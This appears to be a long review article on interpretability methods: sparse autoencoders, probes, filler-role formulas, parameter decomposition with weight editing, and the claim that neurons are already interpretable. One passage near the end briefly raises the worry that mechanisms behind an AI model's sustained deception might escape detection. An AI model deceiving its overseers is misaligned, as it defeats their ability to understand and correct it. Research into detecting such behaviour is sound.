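The penalty encourages this. Suppose the network represents a Siamese cat as a "cat" arrow plus a "Siamese" arrow, each of length 1 and at right angles. An autoencoder with a latent for each arrow has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 (times λ). An autoencoder with a single "Siamese cat" latent, pointing halfway between the two arrows, rebuilds the point equally well with an activation of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41 (times λ). The penalty therefore favors the single latent, which doesn't show that a Siamese cat is a cat.

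Sharkey and colleagues give an example of a related failure, feature absorption. One latent is active for words that begin with "e", except "elephant". The autoencoder has a separate latent for "elephant", whose direction already encodes the first letter, so activating both would increase the sparsity penalty. A researcher who labelled the first latent "begins with e" would be making an error that is very hard to notice. There is some debate about whether splitting is a problem, since "cat" and "Siamese cat" are both reasonable concepts. I think absorption is harder to defend, because no one would choose "begins with e, but not elephant" as a concept.

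Some features can't be represented by a single direction. In several language models, the activations for the twelve months lie in order around a circle, with December next to January. Each latent is one direction, so an autoencoder has to cover a circle in pieces. If a feature can be anywhere on a circle, such as the date within a year, and k evenly spaced latents cover it with one active at a time, the squared error for the worst-placed dates is sin²(180°/k) of the squared length. That is half for 4 latents, 6.7 percent for 12 and about 0.1 percent for 100.

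Four latents pointing up, down, left and right could rebuild every date exactly by using two at once, but halfway between two of them the penalty would again be 1.41 instead of 1. The penalty therefore favours many small pieces. The result is a long list of dates that doesn't record that 31 December comes just before 1 January. The angles between the directions still hold that information, but someone has to think to look there. Sharkey and colleagues see this as a possible limit on the whole approach, because a list of features won't be enough to understand a network if the arrangement of features relative to each other affects what it does.

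### The comparison with simple probes

Someone who already knows which property to look for can train a probe, which takes fewer resources than splitting the network's activity into learned features. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one property from the network's activations.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of probes on raw activations and probes on autoencoder latents. The probes had to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a chat model. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. A probe limited to one autoencoder latent failed to fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 latents fitted them and handled similar requests well, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. Training the autoencoder on chat data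 closed about half of the gap. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

The result was disappointing because, if an autoencoder had isolated the concept of harmful intent, a probe using that one latent should have ignored accidental patterns in the training data and coped better with unfamiliar requests. Sharkey and colleagues mention a likely part of the explanation, which is that autoencoders trained on general text tend to have no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats do. A network's basic units, which people hoped autoencoders would find, shouldn't depend on which text the researchers used to train the autoencoder.

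Defenders of autoencoders can answer that the comparison favoured probes. A probe needs labels, so it can only find what someone has already thought of, while the main attraction of an autoencoder is that it might find something unexpected. For example, in a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent was more accurate than the official labels. Performance is also still disputed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists a reply from the same year titled "Actually, sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines". For detecting a known property with plenty of labelled examples, though, a probe is still the obvious method to try first.

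### Splitting contributions to the output

A neuron can be very active and have no effect on the answer, or count against it. An autoencoder trained on activations does not account for these differences. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) presents CODEC, a method that calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the output, then trains an autoencoder on those contributions to find groups of units that contribute together.

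They tested it mainly on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 50,000 photographs. For each photograph, they used integrated gradients to attribute the score of the network's top class to hidden units instead of pixels. They then added up the contributions within each channel (a set of units that look for the same pattern at different places in the image). An autoencoder with three times as many latents as channels learned to rebuild these contributions c as Dz, where z is the vector of latents, by minimizing ‖c − Dz‖². A threshold set weak latents to zero. Each column of D is a "mode", a pattern of channels that act together.

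The modes matched the network's classes better than those from an autoencoder trained on activations, especially in the middle layers, although the autoencoder never saw the class labels. For the class "black widow", the researchers removed the top 2 percent of channels in the two best-matching modes. The network mostly stopped recognising black widows, while its accuracy on other classes barely changed. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Removing a class this way took fewer channels than with modes based on activations.

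These ablations matter because the contributions come from integrated gradients, which can misrepresent how a network responds to changes in its input. However, the reconstruction is only about as accurate as before, accounting for 85 percent of the variation in contributions, against 84 percent for activations. A class label is also easy to explain, and it's unclear how well the method would work on a language model, where we often need to explain a chain of steps.

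### Contents and roles

A list of features doesn't easily capture word order. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it would represent "dogs chase cats" the same way. Separate features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" would solve this, but the number of features would multiply. With 50,000 words and 20 positions, there would be a million features, and nothing in the list would show that the two "cats" features involve the same word.

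McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks store contents and roles separately and combine them by multiplication. Each content, or "filler", has a vector f, and each role has a vector r. The network's activation should then be

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where f ⊗ r is the table of every number in f multiplied by every number in r, and W and b stretch and shift the result. In the simplest case, the letters A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). "CA" is then 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while "AC" is (1, 3).

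The DISCOVER method tests whether a network computes something equivalent to a formula that combines vectors according to roles. Researchers propose a set of roles, fit the vectors to the network's recorded activations, and replace the activations with the formula's output. If the network still gives the right answers, the formula has captured what is needed to produce them.

They tried this on GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available language model from OpenAI, with six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. At every layer, they replaced the model's activations for the variable part of the input. With roles suited to each task, accuracy on all six stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original model's. This result is more impressive because the formula can fail. In small networks trained to rearrange letters, a scheme with 729 roles did worse than another with 21, so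 success doesn't depend only on having more numbers to fit.

The researchers could also edit one part of the formula. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model outputs −14. When they subtracted the vector for 3 in its position and added the vector for 8 in the same position, the model output −34, the correct result for −2 + 8 × −4. Edits of this type worked 97.8 percent of the time. The researchers could also change only a word's role, so that the model treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 percent.

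To check whether roles and fillers are separate, they withheld certain combinations while fitting the formula. For instance, they left out examples with C in third place but kept examples with C elsewhere and with other letters in third place. Except for arithmetic in GPT-OSS, the formula could usually still predict the activations for the missing combinations, which would be impossible if the network had stored each combination as an unrelated feature.

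McCoy and colleagues also trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activations at the full stop. For complex sentences and a middle layer of GPT-OSS, this network succeeded 71 percent of the time with the real activations and 96 percent of the time with the formula's imitation of them. They take this to mean that the model follows the formula imperfectly and that the imitation removes the noise. But the imitation therefore leaves out something present in the real activations, and they acknowledge that these deviations from the formula might be useful to the model.

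Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that this structure explains why the older methods work. A sum of filler-role pairs is a sum of directions, so a sparse autoencoder can find the pairs and a probe can read them. They built working versions of both directly from the fitted formula, and these performed about as well as the usual ones. The formula fit language models less closely, accounting for more than 60 percent of the variation in their activations, compared with more than 90 percent for models designed to summarise sentences. They used only sentences with a fixed pattern of subject, verb and object.

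Unlike autoencoders, DISCOVER requires the researcher to guess the roles in advance. That is feasible for sums and short sentences with a known structure, but nobody knows what the roles would be in an ordinary conversation. Even a good fit doesn't prove that the guess was right, because a richer set of roles than the network uses can fit equally well. McCoy and colleagues' formula, which multiplies fillers by roles, describes the network's resulting activations, but they don't claim that the network produces them that way. Sharkey and colleagues likewise object that sparse autoencoders describe what goes into and comes out of a network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves, which are in the weights.

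## Splitting the weights into separate mechanisms

Parameter decomposition is a way to look for a network's mechanisms by splitting its weights into pieces, so that any given input needs only a few of them. Sharkey helped develop it. The main case for it is in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a report that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) wrote mostly at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

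These methods start from the same objection to feature-based explanations, which is that features describe what a network represents, while the weights do the computing. A transcoder imitates a layer's computation, but it uses a much wider layer, which can represent functions that the original can't. Someone who finds an unwanted step in a transcoder still doesn't know which of the network's weights to change, or whether the transcoder will match the network on unfamiliar text. When the weights themselves are split into pieces, any combination of the pieces is a set of weights that the original network could have had, so changing a piece edits the network itself.

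### A matrix made of two pieces

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, has one reading direction V and one writing direction U. It multiplies each input number by the matching number in V, adds the products, and outputs U multiplied by the total.

The 2-by-2 matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2) turns (x, y) into (3x + y, 2y). W is the sum of two rank-one pieces, A and B. Piece A takes the dot product of the input with (1, 1) and multiplies (2, 1) by the result, so it outputs (x + y) × (2, 1). Piece B takes the dot product with (1, −1) and multiplies (1, −1) by the result, so it outputs (x − y) × (1, −1).

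| Input | Output of A | Output of B | Output of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | (4, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | (3, 0) |

The input (1, 1) uses only A. Deleting B, or half of B, changes nothing.

The four numbers in W don't determine this split, because W is also the sum of a piece that outputs (3x, 0) and a piece that outputs (y, 2y). If the data consist of inputs like (1, 1) and (1, −1), splitting W into A and B is better, because each input uses only one of them but would use both pieces of the second split. If the data consist of inputs like (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second split is better for the same reason. So the best split depends on the data as well as the weights.

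### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues split every matrix this way, and they allow more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, because a network in superposition may have more mechanisms than dimensions. They train the pieces to meet four requirements:

1. The pieces add up to the original weights.
2. As few pieces as possible matter for any one input.
3. Any set of pieces that includes the ones that matter gives the right output.
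4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

To meet the first requirement, the method treats the difference between each matrix and the sum of its pieces as an additional piece. Training shrinks this leftover piece, and the network has to work without it.

For the second, they train another network to look at the model's activations and give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. They then run the model with each piece multiplied by

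m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with g = 0 can end up at any strength, including zero, depending on r. Training penalises high importances, and it also penalises any difference between the output of this altered model and the original output.

Rank-one pieces are simple, but one piece can still do two unrelated things. The team saw pieces that did one thing when the reading was positive and another when it was negative, so they added a penalty that grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often a piece matters. The penalty for one piece that matters half the time is therefore larger than the combined penalty for two that each matter a quarter of the time.

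The third requirement rules out a decomposition that has a separate piece for each training example and one last piece to make the sum correct. Such a decomposition would satisfy the first two requirements, but it would be the equivalent of an autoencoder with one latent for every example.

Suppose we replace A in the small matrix with two copies, one for the input (1, 1) and one for (2, 2), and add a correcting piece equal to −A. With only its own copy switched on, (1, 1) still gives (4, 2). Switching on the other copy as well gives (8, 4), so the third requirement fails. When the requirement holds, we can combine explanations of separate inputs, because the pieces needed for one input don't change the output for another.

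### Why an adversary chooses the removals

Nobody can test every combination of removals, so the method has to sample them, and its versions differ in how they do this. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in 2025 and used pieces that could each be as large as the whole network. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Sharkey described it as a sort of "model unmerging". *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, introduced the rank-one pieces, which take less compute, and chose r at random.

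Random choices of r can hide large errors. Suppose 1,000 pieces have an importance of zero, and half raise a word's score by 0.01 while the other half lower it by 0.01. With random r, the effects nearly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.09. But removing only the pieces that lower the score produces an error of 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random removals alone, an adversary could find combinations that made the output worse than random.

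Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore trains against an adversary, an optimiser that keeps adjusting r to make the error as large as possible. The rest of training adjusts the pieces and importances to keep the error small. They also kept the random removals, partly because these stop training from stalling early.

An unlimited adversary would be too strict. The 1,000 small effects could be interference from mechanisms that the network stores but isn't using on this input, and it seems reasonable to call those unimportant. When the team evaluates a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it finds systematic flaws rather than accidents in one text. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring it for removals that someone might really want to make.

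### A decomposed language model

The team trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and decomposed the 28 million outside its embedding. They supplied 38,912 pieces, and training used about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 pieces mattered at each token.

With all the pieces at full strength, the model predicted text almost as well as the original, with a loss of 2.72 against 2.71 (lower is better). When pieces were removed at random, the loss was 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27 percent of its training. With only the important pieces, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The figure for the GPT-4 autoencoder was similar, at 10 percent, but that autoencoder replaced only one layer of a far larger model.

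Removals chosen by the adversary changed the predictions more, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 25 after 160 steps. The third requirement therefore holds only roughly.

With the same number of active parts, VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders replacing all four MLP layers. The result was the same for all three ways Bushnaq and colleagues counted the parts. However, they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to imitate individual layers. When they trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's lead disappeared, but the transcoders became fragile. This table shows the increase in loss for transcoders that each replace one layer. A transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already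 contain the errors of earlier transcoders.

| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders seem to have learned to compensate for particular errors instead of copying the layers. VPD is less accurate than the best of them but much steadier, as one would expect if its pieces are parts of the original computation. The comparison isn't entirely even, since the transcoders were trained on 500 million tokens and VPD on about 13 billion.

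VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the team varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a somewhat different count). With transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

A second test is less convincing. The team looked for pieces in a small decomposition that had several close matches in a larger one, and found that 2.7 percent of VPD's pieces did, against 57 percent for transcoders. But VPD's pieces don't match well even between two runs that differ only in their random start. Their writing directions have an average best similarity of 0.48, and the test required more than 0.5 to count as a match. Few pieces could therefore have had several matches, whether or not they had split. The low agreement also bears on whether a network has one true decomposition.

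### Attention across several heads

VPD can help explain the attention patterns that transcoder graphs usually take as given, because it also splits the matrices that determine where a head attends. Each head computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each token it could attend to, and it attends most where the query and key match best. A piece of the query matrix and a piece of the key matrix can therefore work as a pair.

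The model has one head that mostly attends to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query piece and one key piece, both active on nearly every token, produce this behaviour in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all these heads, while removing any other query piece had little effect. Someone studying the heads one by one would have seen several partial versions of a single mechanism.

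Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and pairs with a key piece for the word "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is", but they sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### The princess, the prince and the bracket

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". The team searched for the smallest set of pieces that could produce this prediction. Without an adversary, six pieces were enough, and they form two paths. In one, an early MLP layer detects that "princess" is female, and attention in the last layer carries that information to "lost". In the other, an MLP layer detects that "lost" is a verb that a pronoun might follow.

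The six pieces alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. But when an adversary could restore any of the other pieces, wholly or partly, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six pieces can't suppress the mechanisms that favour other words.

A search with an adversary kept 150 pieces, and the adversary could reduce the probability no lower than 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand all 150, but they found the same two paths among the strongest connections. When they removed the last piece on the femaleness path from the original model, the model's top prediction changed to "his". At least one piece on that path is polysemantic, responding to both women's names and some scientific text.

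Another six pieces produce "his" for "The prince lost". Those that carry information from "prince" are less specific to one gender, and using these six on the princess sentence also gives "his". The model therefore seems to produce "his" by default and "her" only when there is evidence for it.

The second example is "< u , v", where the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two MLP pieces reduced this to 0.046 and shifted the model towards other closing symbols such as ")", so it still predicted a closing symbol but lacked the information about which one. Attention brings in that information in at least two steps. The first relevant attention layer carries it forward as part of a general tendency to attend to recent tokens and punctuation. This helps trigger a query in the next layer that specifically matches opening symbols.

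Removing the earlier attention layer's output from the original model cut the probability of ">" to 0.015. When only the pieces in the explanation were switched on, the same removal left the probability at almost 1, so someone testing without an adversary would have concluded that this layer didn't matter. The team's Alignment Forum post, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, says that such results cast doubt on most published methods for finding circuits.

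### Editing the weights by hand

The report's demonstration of editing concerns emoticons, although the report describes it as a change to "emotion predictions". The aim was to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Always predicting "o" after a colon would be wrong for ordinary colons, so the edit had to depend on the context.

The team found six pieces in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept the reading direction of one piece and replaced its writing direction with one that raises the score of "o". The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

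They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to a weight matrix from examples. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The team acknowledge that they chose emoticons because the model had pieces devoted to them. For now, the advantage of editing by hand is that it needs no training examples and people can see what has changed.

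Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report a more precise edit in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Python programmers often type "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In a 12-layer model, the researchers found pieces specific to each phrase and swapped their writing directions. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while most other predictions barely changed, including those of "np" and "pd" in unrelated contexts. Training had not optimised the pieces for swapping, so the result is good evidence that they correspond to something real. However, these are short memorised phrases, and facts about the world will probably be harder to edit.

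Pieces can also guide further training. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the four-layer model, got better results after restricting training to the one piece whose description mentioned only German.

### Cost and distance from large models

Vigouroux and Sharkey write that decomposing large models takes "vast compute". Based on the settings Bushnaq and colleagues published, their network for estimating importances has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model it analyses. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training that network alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model.

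Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what the network uses for a chosen kind of text and leaving everything else in one leftover piece. When they applied this to the four-layer model's handling of CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, it took about 7 percent of the computation of the full decomposition. The 1,638 pieces they found could predict CSS approximately as the original model does, but did very badly on every other language they tried. However, if a network has two mechanisms for the same task, the method may find one and leave the other in the leftover piece.

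Attribution graphs built from these pieces don't give the rule connecting one piece to another, so nobody can calculate the model's output from a graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is, and consider their penalties stand-ins for one.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post worried that VPD favours pieces that matter on few tokens, while the most important mechanisms, such as those behind sustained deception, might be active on many. VPD can find mechanisms that are active on many tokens, since it found attention pieces that are active on nearly every token, but its penalties do discourage them.

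As of July 2026, the four-layer model was still the largest fully decomposed, according to Vigouroux and Sharkey. Their own 12-layer model has 85 million weights outside its embedding, about the size of GPT-2 small, and they say frontier models are several orders of magnitude larger than those that have been fully decomposed. The Alignment Forum post nevertheless calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) claims that VPD's decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable and poor for editing. That conclusion favors the competing method the paper proposes, but VPD's developers have not yet published a full decomposition of a larger model that would refute it.

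## Reading the neurons as they are

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition both replace a network's neurons with parts found through further training. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers mostly don't need this replacement. He thinks most neurons in a modern network already have one main function, and that researchers missed this because they had weak tools, studied badly designed networks, and gave up too early on finding what the inputs that activate a neuron have in common.

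Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that made polysemantic neurons widely known, and now works at Goodfire, the company where parameter decomposition was mostly developed. He calls his essay informal and its conclusion a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers can trace circuits through the network's own neurons without worrying that a substitute reaches the same answers in a different way.

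### The cat, the car and the V

The best-known polysemantic neuron is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at its images again for a single thing they might show and decided that it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that V-shaped flames excite it and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Cammarata counts more than a hundred similar neurons in InceptionV1, each detecting one pose across cars, dogs and other objects.

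The flames and pool tables are the best evidence here, because nobody who thought of the neuron as a cat-and-car detector would have predicted them. Finding a common factor in a list one has already seen is much easier. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a favourable commentary, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and explains it by saying that Italy makes all of them. The example is meant to support Cammarata's view, but it also shows that a unifying description proves little until someone tests it on new inputs. The fur and shiny car bodies in Olah and colleagues' generated images also suggest that the neuron may respond to texture as well as to the V shape.

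The other classic example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. A car detector in one layer seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons in the next. They took this to be superposition, in which the network stores "car" as a combination of unrelated neurons and later neurons recover it from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. This absence is limited evidence because much of the field moved from neurons to learned features soon afterwards, so not many people were looking.

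### InceptionV1 with a better architecture

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense to the people who studied it. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret, and that the rest of the network is broadly legible too.

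On the usual account of superposition, networks mix unrelated features when they run out of neurons, but this network became legible without gaining any. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats superposition as something that certain architectures permit but others don't necessarily. On that view, the changes could have made the network legible by removing superposition, so the experiment doesn't prove that superposition was never there.

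Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which tests the theory more directly. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the smallest networks should have the most arbitrary mixtures. He says their neurons cover broader categories instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. This is some evidence against the theory, at least in image classifiers. A language model has far more to store (Amodei guesses a billion concepts even for a small one), so it may run short of neurons even if an image classifier doesn't.

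### How "iy" becomes "do it yourself"

Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated, and Cammarata explains most of them by a process he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts responding to something similar to what it mainly detects, and then to something similar to that. In a language model, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is small, but someone who saw only the beginning and the end would call the neuron polysemantic.

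Superposition and recursive generalisation explain in nearly opposite ways why two things share a neuron. In superposition, they share it only because they rarely occur together, so a researcher who knows one can infer almost nothing about the other. In recursive generalisation, they share it because the network processes them in similar ways, so a researcher who knows the neuron's main function has a good chance of working out the rest.

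When Cammarata retrains InceptionV1 with its original architecture, the deep layers are still messy. He followed the least interpretable neurons he could find through training, and says that they expanded too far into neighbouring features but did not take on arbitrary new functions.

Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because of the observer's tools. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to web addresses in Base64 (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words again. A Titanic neuron also seemed to respond to unrelated things, because the software showed only the text before each activation. In many of those cases, the neuron was predicting the word "boat".

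He lists superposition as one of five possible reasons for a confusing neuron, alongside poor tools, poor explanations, poor learning and recursive generalisation, but thinks it is rare enough for researchers to ignore.

### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

Most of the excitement about the essay came from its figures for language models, which people have compared as if they measured the same thing.

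| Assessment | Network | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits | One main job for each "pole", often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

The increase from 1.7 to 70 percent comes from changes in how people examined the neurons and what they accepted as an explanation. It doesn't come from better models, because the first two rows concern the same network. It is also too large to be chance, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

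Cammarata started the 2023 project while he worked at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations, and the score measured how closely the predictions matched. A neuron with one clear meaning could score low because GPT-4 described it badly or was bad at predicting activations. The 2026 figures instead measure whether someone with much better AI tools can find one main meaning for a neuron, even if nobody could predict its activations accurately.

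The second and third rows differ in both the network and the unit counted. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so strong positive values count separately from strong negative ones. This makes little difference in GPT-2 XL, whose neurons barely go below zero, but in Qwen3-32B it can split one polysemantic neuron into two monosemantic poles. In the earlier example of three features stored in two neurons, the second neuron was positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3. Although that is a textbook case of superposition, counting by poles would record the neuron as two units that each represent one feature.

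Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, Cammarata classifies about 7 percent as having two related jobs and 2 to 4 percent as not yet understood. He acknowledges that these numbers depend on what counts as one thing and how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. When he looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He would prefer people to treat all these figures as a rough guide rather than a score.

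Other results from 2023 were as bleak as OpenAI's. Cammarata mentions Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who had a person rate the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That model was tiny, and Cammarata thinks larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, so the two findings may both be right.

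### Why a modern neuron has two poles

In November, Goodfire published a more technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), whose five authors include Cammarata. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model, which means that each token passes through only some of the model's neurons.

The neurons are of a type called SwiGLU, which is common in current language models. An ordinary ReLU neuron takes one weighted sum of its inputs, but a SwiGLU neuron takes two, called the gate (g) and the up value (u). Its activation is

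a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative numbers close to zero.

| Gate | Up | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

So a positive gate keeps the up value's sign, while a negative gate reverses it and shrinks the value to at most about 28 percent of its size. The neuron then multiplies its writing direction by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so activations of 5.7 and −5.7 push the stream in opposite directions.

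*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) explains why it makes sense to treat the poles separately. When the gate is large, the activation is roughly g × u. Among inputs of a given size, this product is largest when g and u are equal, so the positive pole responds most to the sum of the neuron's gate and up directions. The negative pole responds most to the gate direction minus the up direction. These two directions are nearly at right angles, so the poles respond to different things in the input. They still share one set of weights, though, which is part of what the theory of superposition is meant to explain.

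### How few activations the model needs

Tigges and colleagues first asked how much of the neurons' activity matters. When they ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the model's expert layers in each run, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. They also found that neurons have most of their influence on the rest of the model when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

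If so, a description that covers only a neuron's strongest activations could still cover most of what the neuron does. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier study of one family of InceptionV1 neurons, found that even their weak activations were natural extensions of detecting curves.

But 2.9 percent may be larger than it sounds. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise in loss of just under 5 percent was equivalent to losing almost three quarters of the training. The average can also hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which occur when the gate and the up value are both negative, as in the last row of the table above. The negative gate keeps these activations small unless the up value is very negative, so a method that keeps only the strongest activations would tend to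 discard them.

### Four tests of a description

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier parts of the network drive it and which later parts use its output. They group cases with similar connections and call each group a mode. A neuron that responds to two kinds of text has a single mode if the network uses it the same way for both. They report that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode with far more causal influence than the others. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

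AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and the researchers tested the descriptions in four ways.

Detection tests whether a judge model, given a neuron's description, can tell which passages will activate the neuron. Accuracy was 95 percent when the other passages were random text. This is a fairly easy test, because random text will rarely resemble whatever the neuron detects. A high score also doesn't show that the neuron responds to only one thing. The description "cat faces and car fronts" would score well, and so would "Colorado" with no mention of tornadoes.

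Mode classification is about telling a neuron's modes apart, so it is more relevant to neurons with several jobs.

In simulation, a model uses the description of a neuron to estimate its activation at every token. The researchers ablate the neuron, which damages the network's predictions, and then put the estimated activations in its place. This recovered 73 percent of the damage that they considered recoverable. Simulation is the most informative of the tests because it measures how well the estimates can replace the neuron's activations inside the network. However, the figure applies only to strong activations, and the share of the total damage recovered was lower because the researchers considered only part of it recoverable.

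Finally, in input synthesis, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that only listed familiar examples would be unlikely to lead to such text. However, like an image optimised to excite a neuron, the text shows only what produces the largest activations.

The tests also need to compare neurons with directions that have no special status. A random direction in activation space will respond to some passages more than others, and a capable AI system may well find a way to describe those passages. If its descriptions of random directions were as short and predictive as its descriptions of neurons, the scores would reflect the system's skill at describing. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes. Cammarata's argument depends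 more on how far neurons beat these baselines than on the 95 percent, because he claims that neurons are the network's own building blocks, not just one convenient set of directions among many.

### What researchers outside Goodfire have found

The idea that neurons are usable units had support before Cammarata's essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features.

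In the most detailed comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 publicly available transcoders for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of the learned features were close copies of single neurons. These copies were a minority of each transcoder's features but accounted for more than half of all feature activity in late layers. They were much rarer in early layers. One of the researchers works at Anthropic and the other was on its fellowship programme. Anthropic has done more than any other company to promote learned features, so they had no obvious reason to favour neurons, although they do thank Tigges in their acknowledgements.

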